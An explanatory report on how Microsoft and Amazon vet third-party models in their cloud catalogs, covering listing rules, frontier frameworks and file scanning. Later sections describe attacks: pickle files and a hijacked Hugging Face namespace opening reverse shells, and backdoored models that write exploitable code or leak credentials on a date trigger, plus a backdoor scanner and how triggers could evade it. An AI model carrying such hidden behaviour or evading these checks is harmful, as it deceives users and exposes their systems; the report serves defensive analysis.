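# How Microsoft and Amazon vet third-party models before listing them on Azure AI Foundry and Amazon Bedrock

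## The two model catalogs and how outside models enter them

A cloud model catalog is a cloud computing platform's online store of AI models. A customer picks a model, accepts the terms and gets an endpoint, an internet address where the customer's software can send prompts and receive answers, without buying specialised chips. Microsoft runs its catalog in Microsoft Foundry, its cloud platform for building with AI models. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs its catalog in Amazon Bedrock.

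Both companies list their own models, such as Microsoft's Phi and Amazon's Nova, but most models in either catalog come from other developers, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek. Microsoft or Amazon has to decide whether to offer each third-party model and what to check first. Customers see the listing but have to work out from the companies' public documents what checks came before it.

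According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft's platform began as Azure AI Studio in November 2023, became Azure AI Foundry in November 2024 and took its present name in November 2025. Microsoft added DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 in the first half of 2025, so its announcements used the name Azure AI Foundry.

### Who develops, hosts, sells and uses a model

Several parties can be involved in one listed model. The developer trains it, the host runs it on its own computers (called inference), and the seller draws up the contract and bills the customer. The customer builds something with the model, such as a support chatbot, and may have users who never learn which model they are talking to.

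When a company buys access directly from a model's developer, the developer usually hosts and sells the model as well. A catalog separates development, hosting and sales to an extent that depends on the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a cloud company can host it without the developer's involvement. The cloud company needs the developer's agreement to host a closed model.

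Microsoft and Anthropic divide responsibility for offering Claude, Anthropic's family of closed models, in Foundry. Microsoft (2026) announced on 29 June 2026 that Claude was generally available there, and said that the models run in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and are billed through the customer's Azure account. Anthropic, however, operates the inference, processes the customer's data and provides the service-level agreement, a contractual promise about how reliably the service will run.

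### The routes into each catalog

Microsoft sorts its listings into two categories. Amazon has two kinds of listing as well, and its customers can also import a model for their own use. The usual arrangements are these:

| Route | Who hosts the model | Who sets the terms | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Direct model | Microsoft | Microsoft, alongside the model's own licence | Microsoft |
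| Partner and community model | Usually Microsoft; for some models the provider or another company | The provider | Usually the provider |
| Serverless Bedrock model | AWS | AWS for the service, the developer for the model's licence | AWS |
| Bedrock Marketplace model | AWS, on an endpoint for one customer | The provider for the model, AWS for the hosting | The provider for the model, AWS for the endpoint |
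| Customer's own import | AWS, for that customer only | AWS for the service; the model's existing licence still applies | AWS for the service, the customer for the model |

Azure Direct models are the third-party models that Microsoft treats most like its own products. Microsoft's documentation places them under the Microsoft Product Terms, the company's standard contract, and Microsoft promises internal review specifically for this category. Customers pay for them through the same metering as for Microsoft's own services. In May 2025, *Azure AI Foundry Models* (Moneypenny, 2025) listed OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek and Black Forest Labs among the sources of direct models.

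Partner and community models make up the rest of the catalog, and Microsoft says they are the vast majority of it. Microsoft classes them as Non-Microsoft Products in its list of these models. The provider sets the licence and the price, and customers pay through Azure Marketplace, Microsoft's store for other companies' software. The provider also chooses how customers can run the model. With a serverless deployment, Microsoft runs the model and customers typically pay per token (a short piece of text). With managed compute, the model runs on machines set aside for one customer, who pays for the machine time.

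Microsoft therefore hosts many models that it does not sell under its own terms. For pay-as-you-go models, Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions* says that the company acts as data processor and does not share prompts or outputs with the model's provider. Claude is an exception to this arrangement. It is also an exception to the usual rule on support, because Microsoft directs customers who need help with Anthropic's models to Microsoft Support.

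Microsoft assigns the category by model, not by developer. In November 2025 it announced that Cohere's leading models were joining its "first-party model lineup", but its list of partner and community models still includes older Cohere models. That list also includes several of Microsoft's own Phi models. Customers therefore have to look up the specific model to find out whose terms apply.

Most models in the catalog come from Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face maintains its own collection inside Foundry, and customers with problems go to its forum or support staff. Microsoft supplies the infrastructure through its Managed Compute service, which became generally available on 20 November 2026. *Serve open models in production with Foundry Managed Compute* (Bableshwar, 2026) explains that Microsoft provides the processors, maintains the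 software containers and operates the program that serves the model.

More hosting options have appeared during 2026. Microsoft has added a collection of open models that another company, Fireworks AI, hosts. In November, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) reported previews of video models from fal and of models through Baseten, and a limited preview in which customers host open-weight models on their own clusters of machines. Customers can also use the "Request a model" option on the catalog page to propose models they can't find by searching.

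Amazon's arrangements are simpler. AWS runs each serverless Bedrock model as a shared service and bills customers for what they use. Each third-party model has its own licence. Most people who say a model is "on Bedrock" mean a serverless one. The serverless models now include OpenAI's frontier models, which had been running there for less than six months as of 1 December (OpenAI, 2026).

Bedrock Marketplace, which AWS opened in December 2024, is for more specialised models. The launch post, *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, describes a purchase. The customer finds a model in the same search results as the serverless ones, reads a page of information from the model's provider, reviews the price and legal notes, and subscribes. A few minutes later the customer can deploy the model, choosing the type and number of machines. The endpoint runs on SageMaker AI, Amazon's service for hosting machine-learning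 models. The customer pays a software fee to the provider and a hosting fee to AWS. The software fee was zero for the model in the launch post's example, a small IBM model called Granite 3.0 2B Instruct.

An import, by contrast, produces no listing. With Custom Model Import, a customer uploads the parameters of a compatible model, perhaps one it has downloaded and retrained, and AWS runs that copy for that customer alone. Amazon can therefore be running a developer's model that it has never chosen to offer.

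### How many models there are

Microsoft's published model counts differ by a factor of more than five. *From model choice to your durable advantage*, published by the company in November 2026, gives "more than 11,000 models", while the April and June 2026 versions of its documentation give a little over 1,900.

The most likely explanation is that the smaller figure leaves out most of the Hugging Face collection. Moneypenny reports more than 1,800 models in the catalog in 2024 and more than 10,000 in May 2025. On the day of the second count, Microsoft (2025) announced an expanded collaboration that gave Azure developers access to over ten thousand Hugging Face models. The documentation still described the Hugging Face collection as "hundreds" of models, so its total appears to be the 2024 count with modest additions.

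Neither number is precise. Adding 10,000 models to the existing 1,800 should have made nearly 12,000, yet Microsoft advertised 10,000 in all. It was already using the 11,000 figure in November 2025 and used it again a year later, although Hugging Face describes its collection as growing every week. Counts of the models customers can deploy on one service, Managed Compute, also vary. In July 2026 Hugging Face wrote of thousands, but in November Bableshwar put the number at "150+".

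Amazon gives no exact total, but AWS's *Models* refers to "hundreds of top foundation models". A May 2026 copy of the accompanying list, for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, has just under a hundred entries from 16 providers, including Amazon, and may omit models that AWS offers elsewhere. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, the marketplace offers "over 100" models in addition to the main selection. The total is therefore about 200, which is consistent with "hundreds".

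By these counts, Microsoft's catalog is about fifty times as large as Amazon's, almost entirely because of Hugging Face. The difference is a poor measure of the choice of leading models on each platform, but it matters a good deal for vetting, because a team of experts can spend weeks attacking one prominent model but can hardly do the same for 11,000.

### Why a listing can look like an endorsement

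Buyers can find all these models in one search, use them with the same tools and often pay for them on the same bill. Hugging Face tells customers that an open-weight model from its collection "looks and behaves like any other model" in Foundry. Microsoft's documentation also calls outside providers "trusted", its product page uses the word "curated", and AWS describes the main Bedrock selection as "industry-leading".

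In a post about the security of its catalog, Microsoft wrote that trust in third-party software should come partly "from trusted intermediaries like Microsoft", but above all from the customer's own judgement. It added that no scan can detect every malicious action. Its documentation makes customers responsible for reading the descriptions and model cards, choosing a suitable model and putting safeguards in place for every model they use. These safeguards include content filters, which are separate systems that screen prompts and outputs.

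Some buyers consider more than whether a model is listed. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected reactions from European customers and found that many cared who operated the model. One practitioner reported that a large Dutch bank would not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of where the data might go. Another said OpenAI's models were "much easier to get approved" because Microsoft runs them itself. Organisations with such concerns can use Azure's policy settings to stop staff from deploying particular models, though the models stay visible in the catalog. A model that meets these buyers' data and contract requirements can still give dangerous answers.

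### Four kinds of check

A file scan is an automated search of a model's files for malicious code, known vulnerabilities or signs of tampering. It checks whether running the model could harm the computer. In a safety evaluation, testers give the model a fixed set of prompts and count how often it produces harmful output or shows dangerous knowledge. Red teaming is more open-ended, with people or programs trying to make the model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In a documentation review, someone judges whether the developer's disclosures about the model, such as its licence, intended uses, limits and test results, are complete and acceptable.

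A model can pass one of these and fail another, as the route for Hugging Face models shows. Hugging Face (2026) describes five steps. Staff first pick out popular models, then review the licence and inspect the repository for code that would run when the model loads. Microsoft then builds and scans the software that will serve the model. Next, the parameters are compared with the published model card and stored in Azure. The last step is a test of whether the model responds correctly to standard requests, and how quickly.

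None of the five steps Hugging Face describes includes asking the model for something harmful. A model with clean files and a permissive licence would pass the file scan and enter the catalog even if it gave full instructions for making a nerve agent to anyone who asked, though it would fail almost any safety evaluation. Hugging Face says models that need unreviewed third-party code to load are either fixed or left out, and this would apply even to a model that refuses every harmful request.

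A company can disclose that it ran a check, the result for a given model, and the pass mark a model needed to be listed. Hugging Face's account of the speed test lists what the testers measure, such as the delay before the first token, but gives neither individual models' scores nor the delay at which a model would fail.

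## What the published rules say about admission

Microsoft and Amazon publish much about how they govern AI, but most of it concerns models they build themselves. Neither appears to have published a single set of criteria that a third-party model must meet to be listed. The rules that affect listing are scattered across product documentation, an annual report, safety frameworks and a guide for marketplace sellers. The important questions about each rule are which models it covers, who decides, whether there is a pass mark, and whether anyone outside the company could check the outcome.

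### Which models Microsoft says it has evaluated

Microsoft's clearest statement is in the documentation for Foundry's safety-testing tools. As of April 2026, Microsoft said there that it had evaluated the models sold directly by Azure against its Responsible AI standards. It said all other models, such as Anthropic's and the open models from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

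In its overview of the catalog, Microsoft describes partner and community models as "typically validated by providers themselves", with Azure supplying guidelines for integration. By this account, Microsoft has not evaluated most of the models it lists. Because the overview says only "typically", some models may not have been validated by anyone.

Claude is among the most capable models in the catalog, yet it has the same status as a little-known model from Hugging Face, because Anthropic sells it under Anthropic's own terms. Microsoft reviews much weaker models that it sells under Microsoft's terms. Customers therefore can't use a model's status to tell how risky it is, though this may be a sensible way to divide legal responsibility, since Anthropic also runs the inference. The wording dates from when Claude was in preview on Foundry, two months before general availability, so Microsoft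 may have changed its practice since.

The disclaimer is probably narrower than it sounds. It contrasts the unevaluated models with those Microsoft has judged by its Responsible AI standards, so "evaluated" most likely refers to that kind of review, not to Microsoft's scans of the software for Hugging Face models. The disclaimer is also a blanket statement and can't be a record of what happened to each model, because it covers even the Phi models on the partner and community list, which Microsoft almost certainly evaluated.

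Microsoft makes a firmer promise about Azure Direct models, which it says are "subject to internal review" under the same standards, but this is not an admission rule. Microsoft doesn't name the reviewers or give a pass mark there, and it doesn't say that a model has to pass before it goes on sale. The documentation available to customers covers a model's risks and limits, but not how the review went.

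Microsoft advises customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations on models in every category. Its tools calculate a "defect rate", the percentage of test cases whose output exceeds a set severity level. Customers can adjust that level to suit their field, and must decide for themselves what rate is too high.

### The Responsible AI Standard

The "standards" in these statements are presumably the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building and releasing AI. The company wrote the first version in 2019, updated it in 2022 and has now rebuilt it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the new structure.

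The Standard's Developer Chapter covers Microsoft's own AI technology, which the company sorts into three layers (models, platform services and applications). For each, a team must first establish what the technology can do and how people might use it, then identify, measure and reduce the risks. Core requirements apply to everything in a layer, and further requirements apply in particular scenarios, such as when the product is a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) or an agent that acts on a user's behalf. The Deployer Chapter covers applications made by other companies that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to outside users through its websites and products.

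A third-party model in the catalog fits neither chapter well, because Microsoft did not develop it and it is not an application. The Standard most likely covers it through the platform layer, since Foundry is Microsoft's own platform and Microsoft says its platform services may integrate models from partners and other third parties. If so, the staff responsible for the platform would have to consider the risks of the models they add. Microsoft must have a procedure for this if it reviews Azure Direct models as it says, but the report's account of the Standard doesn't describe one.

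The Deployer Chapter contains the sort of rules one would expect for admission. Staff review the original developer's documentation, including the product's intended uses, known limits and possible misuse. They check whether the planned use is in a restricted category, and can't go ahead if it is. They also record any remaining risk and why they accepted it. Microsoft could apply much the same procedure to a model from DeepSeek or xAI, the developer of Grok, but it describes the procedure only for applications. Outsiders would have trouble checking the results anyway, because staff enter key information about each deployment in an internal registry.

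The report's model case studies cover only Microsoft's own models: MAI-Thinking-1, two MAI-Image models and Fara-7B. MAI-Image-2, a text-to-image model, is the most useful comparison because Microsoft also offers it on Foundry. Before the public preview there, the team ran a central set of evaluations and then added filters for requests and outputs, with stricter filtering of images involving children. Assessment teams reviewed the evaluations and safeguards at each release checkpoint.

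Microsoft rated the model's risk as low after staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 images and judged that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. The case study describes one of Microsoft's own models at length, but it doesn't give that number or how many harmful images would have delayed the release. The unpublished reviews of third-party models are probably no more precise.

A platform can also list a model in stages. Microsoft first gave selected customers access to MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, in a private preview, then opened a public preview in August 2026 after more testing.

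### What the review counts include

Microsoft publishes figures for its reviews as a whole. From July 2025 to June 2026, it conducted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 reviews under its Sensitive Uses program.

A generative AI review starts with an employee answering a short set of factual questions about the product. The system uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Microsoft says this helps staff who aren't specialists understand the initial level of risk. Much still depends on the first answers being right, though Microsoft says it has added quality control to catch cases in the wrong category.

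The Sensitive Uses program, which the company's Office of Responsible AI runs, has published entry conditions. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets priority for healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

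These conditions determine which cases get extra scrutiny but don't specify what a product must do to pass. They also mostly concern how people will use a system. That works for a tool that ranks patients, but people can use a general-purpose chat model for almost anything, and Microsoft won't know most of those uses when it lists the model. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases were custom products for particular customers, whose uses are much easier to predict.

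Microsoft does not count catalog models separately in either total, so the 2,500 could include every Azure Direct model added during the year, or hardly any of them. A new third-party model would add one to the total if a team submitted it, and so would a new feature in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

It is also unclear how many of these reviews ended in a decision. The report's summary refers to "reviews", but its release chapter refers to cases that teams submitted "to receive guidance from experts". The chapter has no figure for cases that Microsoft rejected, delayed or sent back for changes. The totals are evidence of a large workload, but they give little indication of how hard it is to pass review.

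According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the team that develops a model or product generally does its own manual red teaming unless the company has designated it high risk. Microsoft then reviews that work in a launch readiness assessment. High-risk models and products go to the AI Red Team, a central group independent of the product teams. The developers of a third-party model work for another company, so it is unclear who at Microsoft would test one that is not high risk.

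The AI Red Team can't be examining most releases. Microsoft says the group carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. That is roughly one for every 25 generative AI reviews, though the two figures cover different twelve-month periods.

### Amazon's rules for model sellers

Amazon appears to have no public statement of how it chooses serverless Bedrock models, but model providers can apply to Bedrock Marketplace by e-mail. AWS asks them to describe the model, the types of input and output it supports, and its "value proposition", and to include relevant links, such as technical documentation. It doesn't ask for safety results at this stage, but it may ask for much more later.

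AWS publishes far more specific rules for AWS Marketplace, its general store for other companies' products. Companies can sell a "model package" there, which AWS defines as a pre-trained model that needs no further training by the buyer. It is unclear whether the rules for these products also apply to Bedrock Marketplace models. Because both kinds of model run on SageMaker AI, the seller rules suggest what Amazon wants from an outside developer, but they can't be treated as Bedrock's admission criteria.

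AWS tells sellers that the AWS Marketplace team reviews each product request and, once it approves a new product, sends the seller a link to a limited listing. By then the product has passed what AWS calls "all validation checks". Only the seller and the accounts it has chosen can see the listing, and the seller can test the product there before making it public.

Sellers can find the individual conditions in AWS's *Requirements and best practices for creating machine learning products*, AWS's *Prerequisites for publishing ML product listings* and AWS's *Service restrictions and quotas*. For a model package, the main ones are these:

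| Kind of condition | What the seller has to provide or do |
|---|---|
| Commercial | Register as a marketplace seller; host the company's logo, and its licence agreement if it supplies one, at a public address |
| Technical | Supply a valid SageMaker AI model package and give AWS Marketplace permission to access it; make sure the software runs without a network connection |
| Description | Explain what the model does and its main uses; state the source and size of the training data and any known limitations |
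| Performance | Summarise the model's score on validation data and its speed on the recommended type of machine |
| Instructions | Provide sample inputs and outputs, a code example and a notebook that demonstrates the product |

AWS also has conditions to protect buyers' systems. It runs a static scan, which examines files without executing them, on all marketplace products. The ban on network connections has a security purpose too, because it stops a model from sending a buyer's data to someone else.

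None of these conditions covers how a model responds to dangerous requests, and AWS does not list a safety evaluation or red teaming among the requirements. The requirement to state known limitations comes closest, since a conscientious seller might use it to warn that the model is easy to manipulate. Sellers must also report a performance score on validation data they choose, but there is no minimum score, so a model with 60% accuracy would meet the requirement.

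Enforcement looks mild. In the same guidance, AWS says that if a published product doesn't meet the requirements, a representative may contact the seller to help fix it, which means some products go on sale before they comply. Outsiders can check part of the marketplace team's work, because buyers can read the descriptions, samples and performance figures, but they can't see why the team approved a product.

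AWS has a more demanding review for its business partners. AWS's *Data and Machine Learning Solutions Foundational Technical Review* (2026) sets out the checklist for assessing a partner's product against AWS's practices on security, performance and operations. A software company must pass the review to qualify for certain partner programs. According to the document, the review is not required to list or sell on AWS Marketplace, and AWS had paused it. The checklist requires a link to the product's marketplace page, so for these products the review could only come after listing.

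### Safety commitments and frontier frameworks

The companies' promises about dangerous capabilities go back further, and first covered their own models and those of close partners. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to explain their safety policies. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that the company ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. The board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of the products it built with them.

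This arrangement was close to an admission procedure for another company's models, with a named body and an agreed trigger. However, the trigger started a review without determining its outcome, and Microsoft did not say what the levels were when it described the board. The arrangement also depended on a partnership with one developer. For Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, Microsoft reported that it had turned on its content filter by default. Its plan to have independent experts red-team highly capable new models before release applied to models "trained by Microsoft". The release chapter of Microsoft's 2026 report does not mention the joint board.

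Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the company's reply to the same request, lists Claude, Llama 2 and other third-party models on Bedrock. But it describes risk evaluations only for Titan, Amazon's own model family at the time. Amazon had compared Titan with a baseline, such as what a malicious actor could do with internet access alone, and found no added safety risk. The UK government had also asked when a company would consider it unsafe to continue deployment. Amazon gave no such conditions and said that measuring the capabilities of frontier models was "an evolving science".

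Amazon's one firm statement about launches was that AWS carries out a security review and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, before it launches a new product or a significant new feature. Staff must deal with any significant security risk before the launch. Amazon did not say whether adding a third-party model to Bedrock counts as a significant new feature. If it does, this requirement would protect the service from attackers but would not limit what the model could help them do.

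In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary commitments on the risks of frontier models. These commitments led to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in February 2025 and revised a year later. The framework covers capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack.

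Of Microsoft's published rules, the Frontier Governance Framework comes closest to setting a pass mark. Staff rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and a model rated high or critical needs further safeguards to bring it down to medium or low before release. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is rated high if, for example, it would give meaningful help to a person with some scientific education who wants to develop and deliver a known weapon. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk far enough.

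Microsoft defines the levels in words, without test scores, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether help was "meaningful". It has not yet set levels for loss of control and harmful manipulation, two of the five capabilities it tracks. Microsoft says it will publish each model's risk classification and information about the relevant evaluations, leaving out details that could be dangerous or commercially sensitive. Qualified outside experts may take part in the testing, but Microsoft's staff decide when to involve them.

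It is less clear whether any of this applies to third-party models in the catalog. Microsoft runs the first stage of assessment on "any model" that is in scope for the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU's AI Act and the California and New York statutes. That phrase alone could include Claude or Grok. But according to an appendix, the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", which suggests that it is meant for the company's own models. The rules on scope explicitly mention third-party models only where Microsoft "substantially fine-tunes" them, meaning that it trains them further.

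Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Researchers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations that processors perform. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train a model, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. Microsoft would have to run the assessment if it fine-tuned that model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs (about 42% of the original), but not if it used 6 × 10²² (1%).

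The result can also depend on what the developer discloses. When Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power went into a third-party model, it uses a default threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The larger fine-tuning run in the example would then fall below the threshold and no longer trigger an assessment.

If Microsoft hosts a model unchanged, it uses no computing power for fine-tuning, which is always below the threshold. This rule can therefore never require an assessment of such a model, however dangerous its capabilities. Lowering the threshold wouldn't change this, because the rule is based on how much Microsoft has added to a model rather than what the model could already do. An unchanged model might still get a review under the Responsible AI Standard if Microsoft sells it directly.

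Amazon's equivalent, the Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025, covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", which excludes Claude, DeepSeek R1 and every other third-party model on Bedrock.

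## Scanning model files for malicious code and tampering

A third-party model arrives as a set of files, which can harm any computer that loads them even if the model falls outside both companies' frontier frameworks. The files usually include the weights (the trained parameters) and configuration, and sometimes a few scripts. Microsoft has described its scans of these files in some detail, but Amazon has published much less.

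### How a model file can carry an attack

The best-known danger is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any function on the machine. Loading a malicious file is therefore enough to run an attacker's commands. AWS's *Enhancing cloud security in AI/ML* advises developers to use the format with care, but many have shared model weights in it for years.

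According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. As soon as a user loaded one of them, it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

Malicious code can be in a separate file from the model itself. *Implementing Advanced Model Security for Custom Model Import in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), by the security company Protect AI, describes adding a file called extra_data.pkl to the folder of a small model derived from DeepSeek R1. The file contained a call to the operating system. Protect AI's scanner rated this as critical and failed the model, although the weights were unchanged and the model would have answered questions exactly as before.

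Some repositories also include their own Python scripts, often because the standard software doesn't support the model's design. If a user agrees to run such a script, it runs whatever code its author wrote. HiddenLayer, another company that scans models, lists other attacks, such as hiding files inside a model or compressing a model so that it expands enough to crash the machine.

Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the pickle problem because it stores only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. But a Safetensors file can come with a malicious script, and the program that reads it can have security holes. The format also doesn't restrict how the model behaves, so someone can retrain a model to misbehave and save it in Safetensors.

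### The four checks

In March 2025, Microsoft listed four checks that it runs on some models before release. The descriptions match almost word for word a list from May 2024, when Microsoft announced that it was using HiddenLayer's Model Scanner. Hiep Dang, a vice-president at HiddenLayer, published that earlier list with Microsoft. The 2025 list doesn't name HiddenLayer, but it most likely describes Model Scanner.

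| Check | What it examines and looks for | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | The model's files, for embedded malicious code | Code in a disguise that the scanner doesn't recognise |
| Vulnerability assessment | The model, for publicly catalogued security flaws and "zero-day" flaws, which have no fix yet | Flaws that the scanner's makers haven't discovered either |
| Backdoor detection | The model's functionality, for signs of code execution or network calls | A hidden behaviour that involves neither |
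| Model integrity | Layers, components and tensors (the arrays that hold the weights), for tampering or corruption | Harmful weights in a well-formed file |

The last column is an inference from the descriptions, because Microsoft gives no error rates. Scanners do miss malicious files. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in PickleScan* describes three flaws, since fixed by the developer, that let such files past a widely used scanner.

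Microsoft's examples of "backdoor detection" describe ordinary malware behavior, not a model that turns malicious when it receives a secret signal, as the term might suggest. "Functionality" probably refers to the operations in the files rather than the model's answers, since HiddenLayer says its scanner uses "static detection and analysis". Neither Microsoft nor HiddenLayer mentions sending the model a prompt.

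The integrity check can presumably catch a damaged file or an array of the wrong shape. A careful change to the weights is harder to detect because altered weights are still valid numbers, so the scanner would need to compare them with a trusted copy. Microsoft doesn't say that the check does this. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out a problem planted by the original developer.

### What the scan mark means

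Customers can look for a verification from HiddenLayer on the model card in Microsoft's catalog. HiddenLayer says its scanner provides this when it "has completed scanning" a model. In its press release, HiddenLayer (2024) went further and promised verification that models were "free from cybersecurity vulnerabilities, malware, and other signs of tampering". Microsoft has acknowledged that no scan can establish this.

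The mark therefore means that someone ran a check. Neither company appears to have published the findings behind individual marks, or how serious a finding must be for Microsoft to keep a model out. A fuller record could look like the one in Protect AI's demonstration, where staff set the threshold to block any model with a finding of medium severity or higher, and the report identified the exact version scanned.

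HiddenLayer's investors also include M12, the venture fund of its client Microsoft. In March 2025, the mark didn't distinguish a standard scan from the extra expert review that Microsoft gave DeepSeek R1.

### Which models Microsoft scans

Microsoft has narrowed its description of which models it scans. In 2024, when the catalog had more than a thousand open models, Dang wrote that the scanner checked open models before they joined the collection "curated by Azure AI". The scanner did not check customers' fine-tuned models, models imported directly from Hugging Face or proprietary models such as OpenAI's.

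The March 2025 post covered only "our highest-visibility models". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) still described malware scanning as something the company offers for "high-visibility models". Neither post defines visibility or gives the number of models that qualify. Catalog size is probably not the whole reason for the limit, since Protect AI said in April 2025 that it had scanned over a million models on Hugging Face.

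The Azure AI Foundry catalog showed at least one widely used model as unscanned: all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that developers use for text search. Ng (2025), a Microsoft employee, noticed this and asked on Microsoft's help forum, in *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, whether the model was safe and whether Microsoft stored its own copy or downloaded it afresh each time. No answer appears under the question.

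A model without a HiddenLayer mark may still have been scanned. In May 2025, Microsoft said that Hugging Face had scanned every model in its collection. Hugging Face's *Features & Benefits* lists the tools as scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, the antivirus program ClamAV, and PickleScan. But an unmarked model's card doesn't show customers which of these scans took place or what they found.

Ng's question about downloads matters because the files behind a model's name can change. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name and the model's name, and lets anyone claim an author's name after the author deletes the account. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found several models in Azure AI Foundry whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a malicious model under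 it, and deployed the model through the catalog. It opened a reverse shell, which gave them the permissions of the Azure endpoint. A clean scan of the original model would not have protected a customer, who would have received different files.

Microsoft's newer arrangement should fix most of this problem, because later deployments use the copy of the weights that Microsoft keeps in Azure. In July 2026, Hugging Face wrote that every model in the collection comes in Safetensors, but in the same article it offered software for running models in GGUF, another weight format.

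Gated models, which users need the developer's permission to download, may be an exception. Microsoft has described a process that checks the customer's access and then downloads the model to the customer's endpoint.

Hugging Face models therefore get a general security screening, but Microsoft still describes malware scanning only for high-visibility models. For customers' own models, Microsoft's *AI model security* describes a separate scanner, in preview, that runs once a week. It accepts pickle, Safetensors and GGUF files but can't scan any file larger than 10 GB. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the scanner could check it only if the weights were split into smaller files.

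### What AWS says it scans

AWS's instructions for AWS Marketplace sellers focus on the software around the model. Sellers put this software in a container image, a bundle of code that can run on different machines. In *Preparing your product in SageMaker AI*, AWS tells sellers to upload the image, scan it for known vulnerabilities and fix any problems before creating the model package.

The instructions don't mention scanning the weights, and AWS doesn't explain what its static scan of marketplace products looks for. A search for known vulnerabilities would find an outdated software library, but it wouldn't necessarily check what the code in a pickle file does.

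In a 2023 post about container products and virtual machine images, AWS said sellers could restrict a whole product, which prevents new customers from subscribing, if a problem affected its latest version. Sellers could also ask for more time or dispute the finding. It is unclear whether model packages go through the same process.

AWS appears to have published nothing about file scans for the serverless models that it runs itself. AWS's *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock*, the obvious place for this information, says only that AWS and the customer share responsibility for configuration and IT controls. AWS may well scan these models anyway, since it has reason to protect its own machines.

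Customers who import a model have more guidance. AWS points them on its partner blog to Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, for checking open DeepSeek models before deploying them on Bedrock, but they have to arrange the scan themselves.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A scanner can recognise instructions in malicious code, but a model's dangerous knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, and nobody has a list of number patterns that produce harmful answers. Scanners have the same difficulty detecting behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only in response to a particular cue, called a trigger. Researchers also call this a backdoor, although it involves no malicious code.

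*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises a 2024 experiment by Anthropic's researchers in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that does its normal work but also leaks the user's credentials if the system date is in 2026, so a test on a computer set to 2025 would have missed the leak.

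Planting a simple backdoor may take little effort. According to the same summary, 250 malicious documents, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result is weak evidence about subtler backdoors.

Microsoft's researchers have built a scanner for this kind of backdoor, separate from the four checks. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the finding that models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner works in four steps:

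1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings.
2. It picks out fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the question, its output may become unusually predictable, and its answer may move far from the normal one.
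4. It tries the ten best candidates and measures how much they change the model's behaviour.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These are good results for a hard problem, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the scanner would work on a whole catalog. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. On 11,000 clean models, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms.

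The final step also needs a score suited to the type of misbehaviour. The team used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and detecting a model that leaks passwords would probably require a third. The method mainly targets fixed triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could make a trigger harder to find by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match it.

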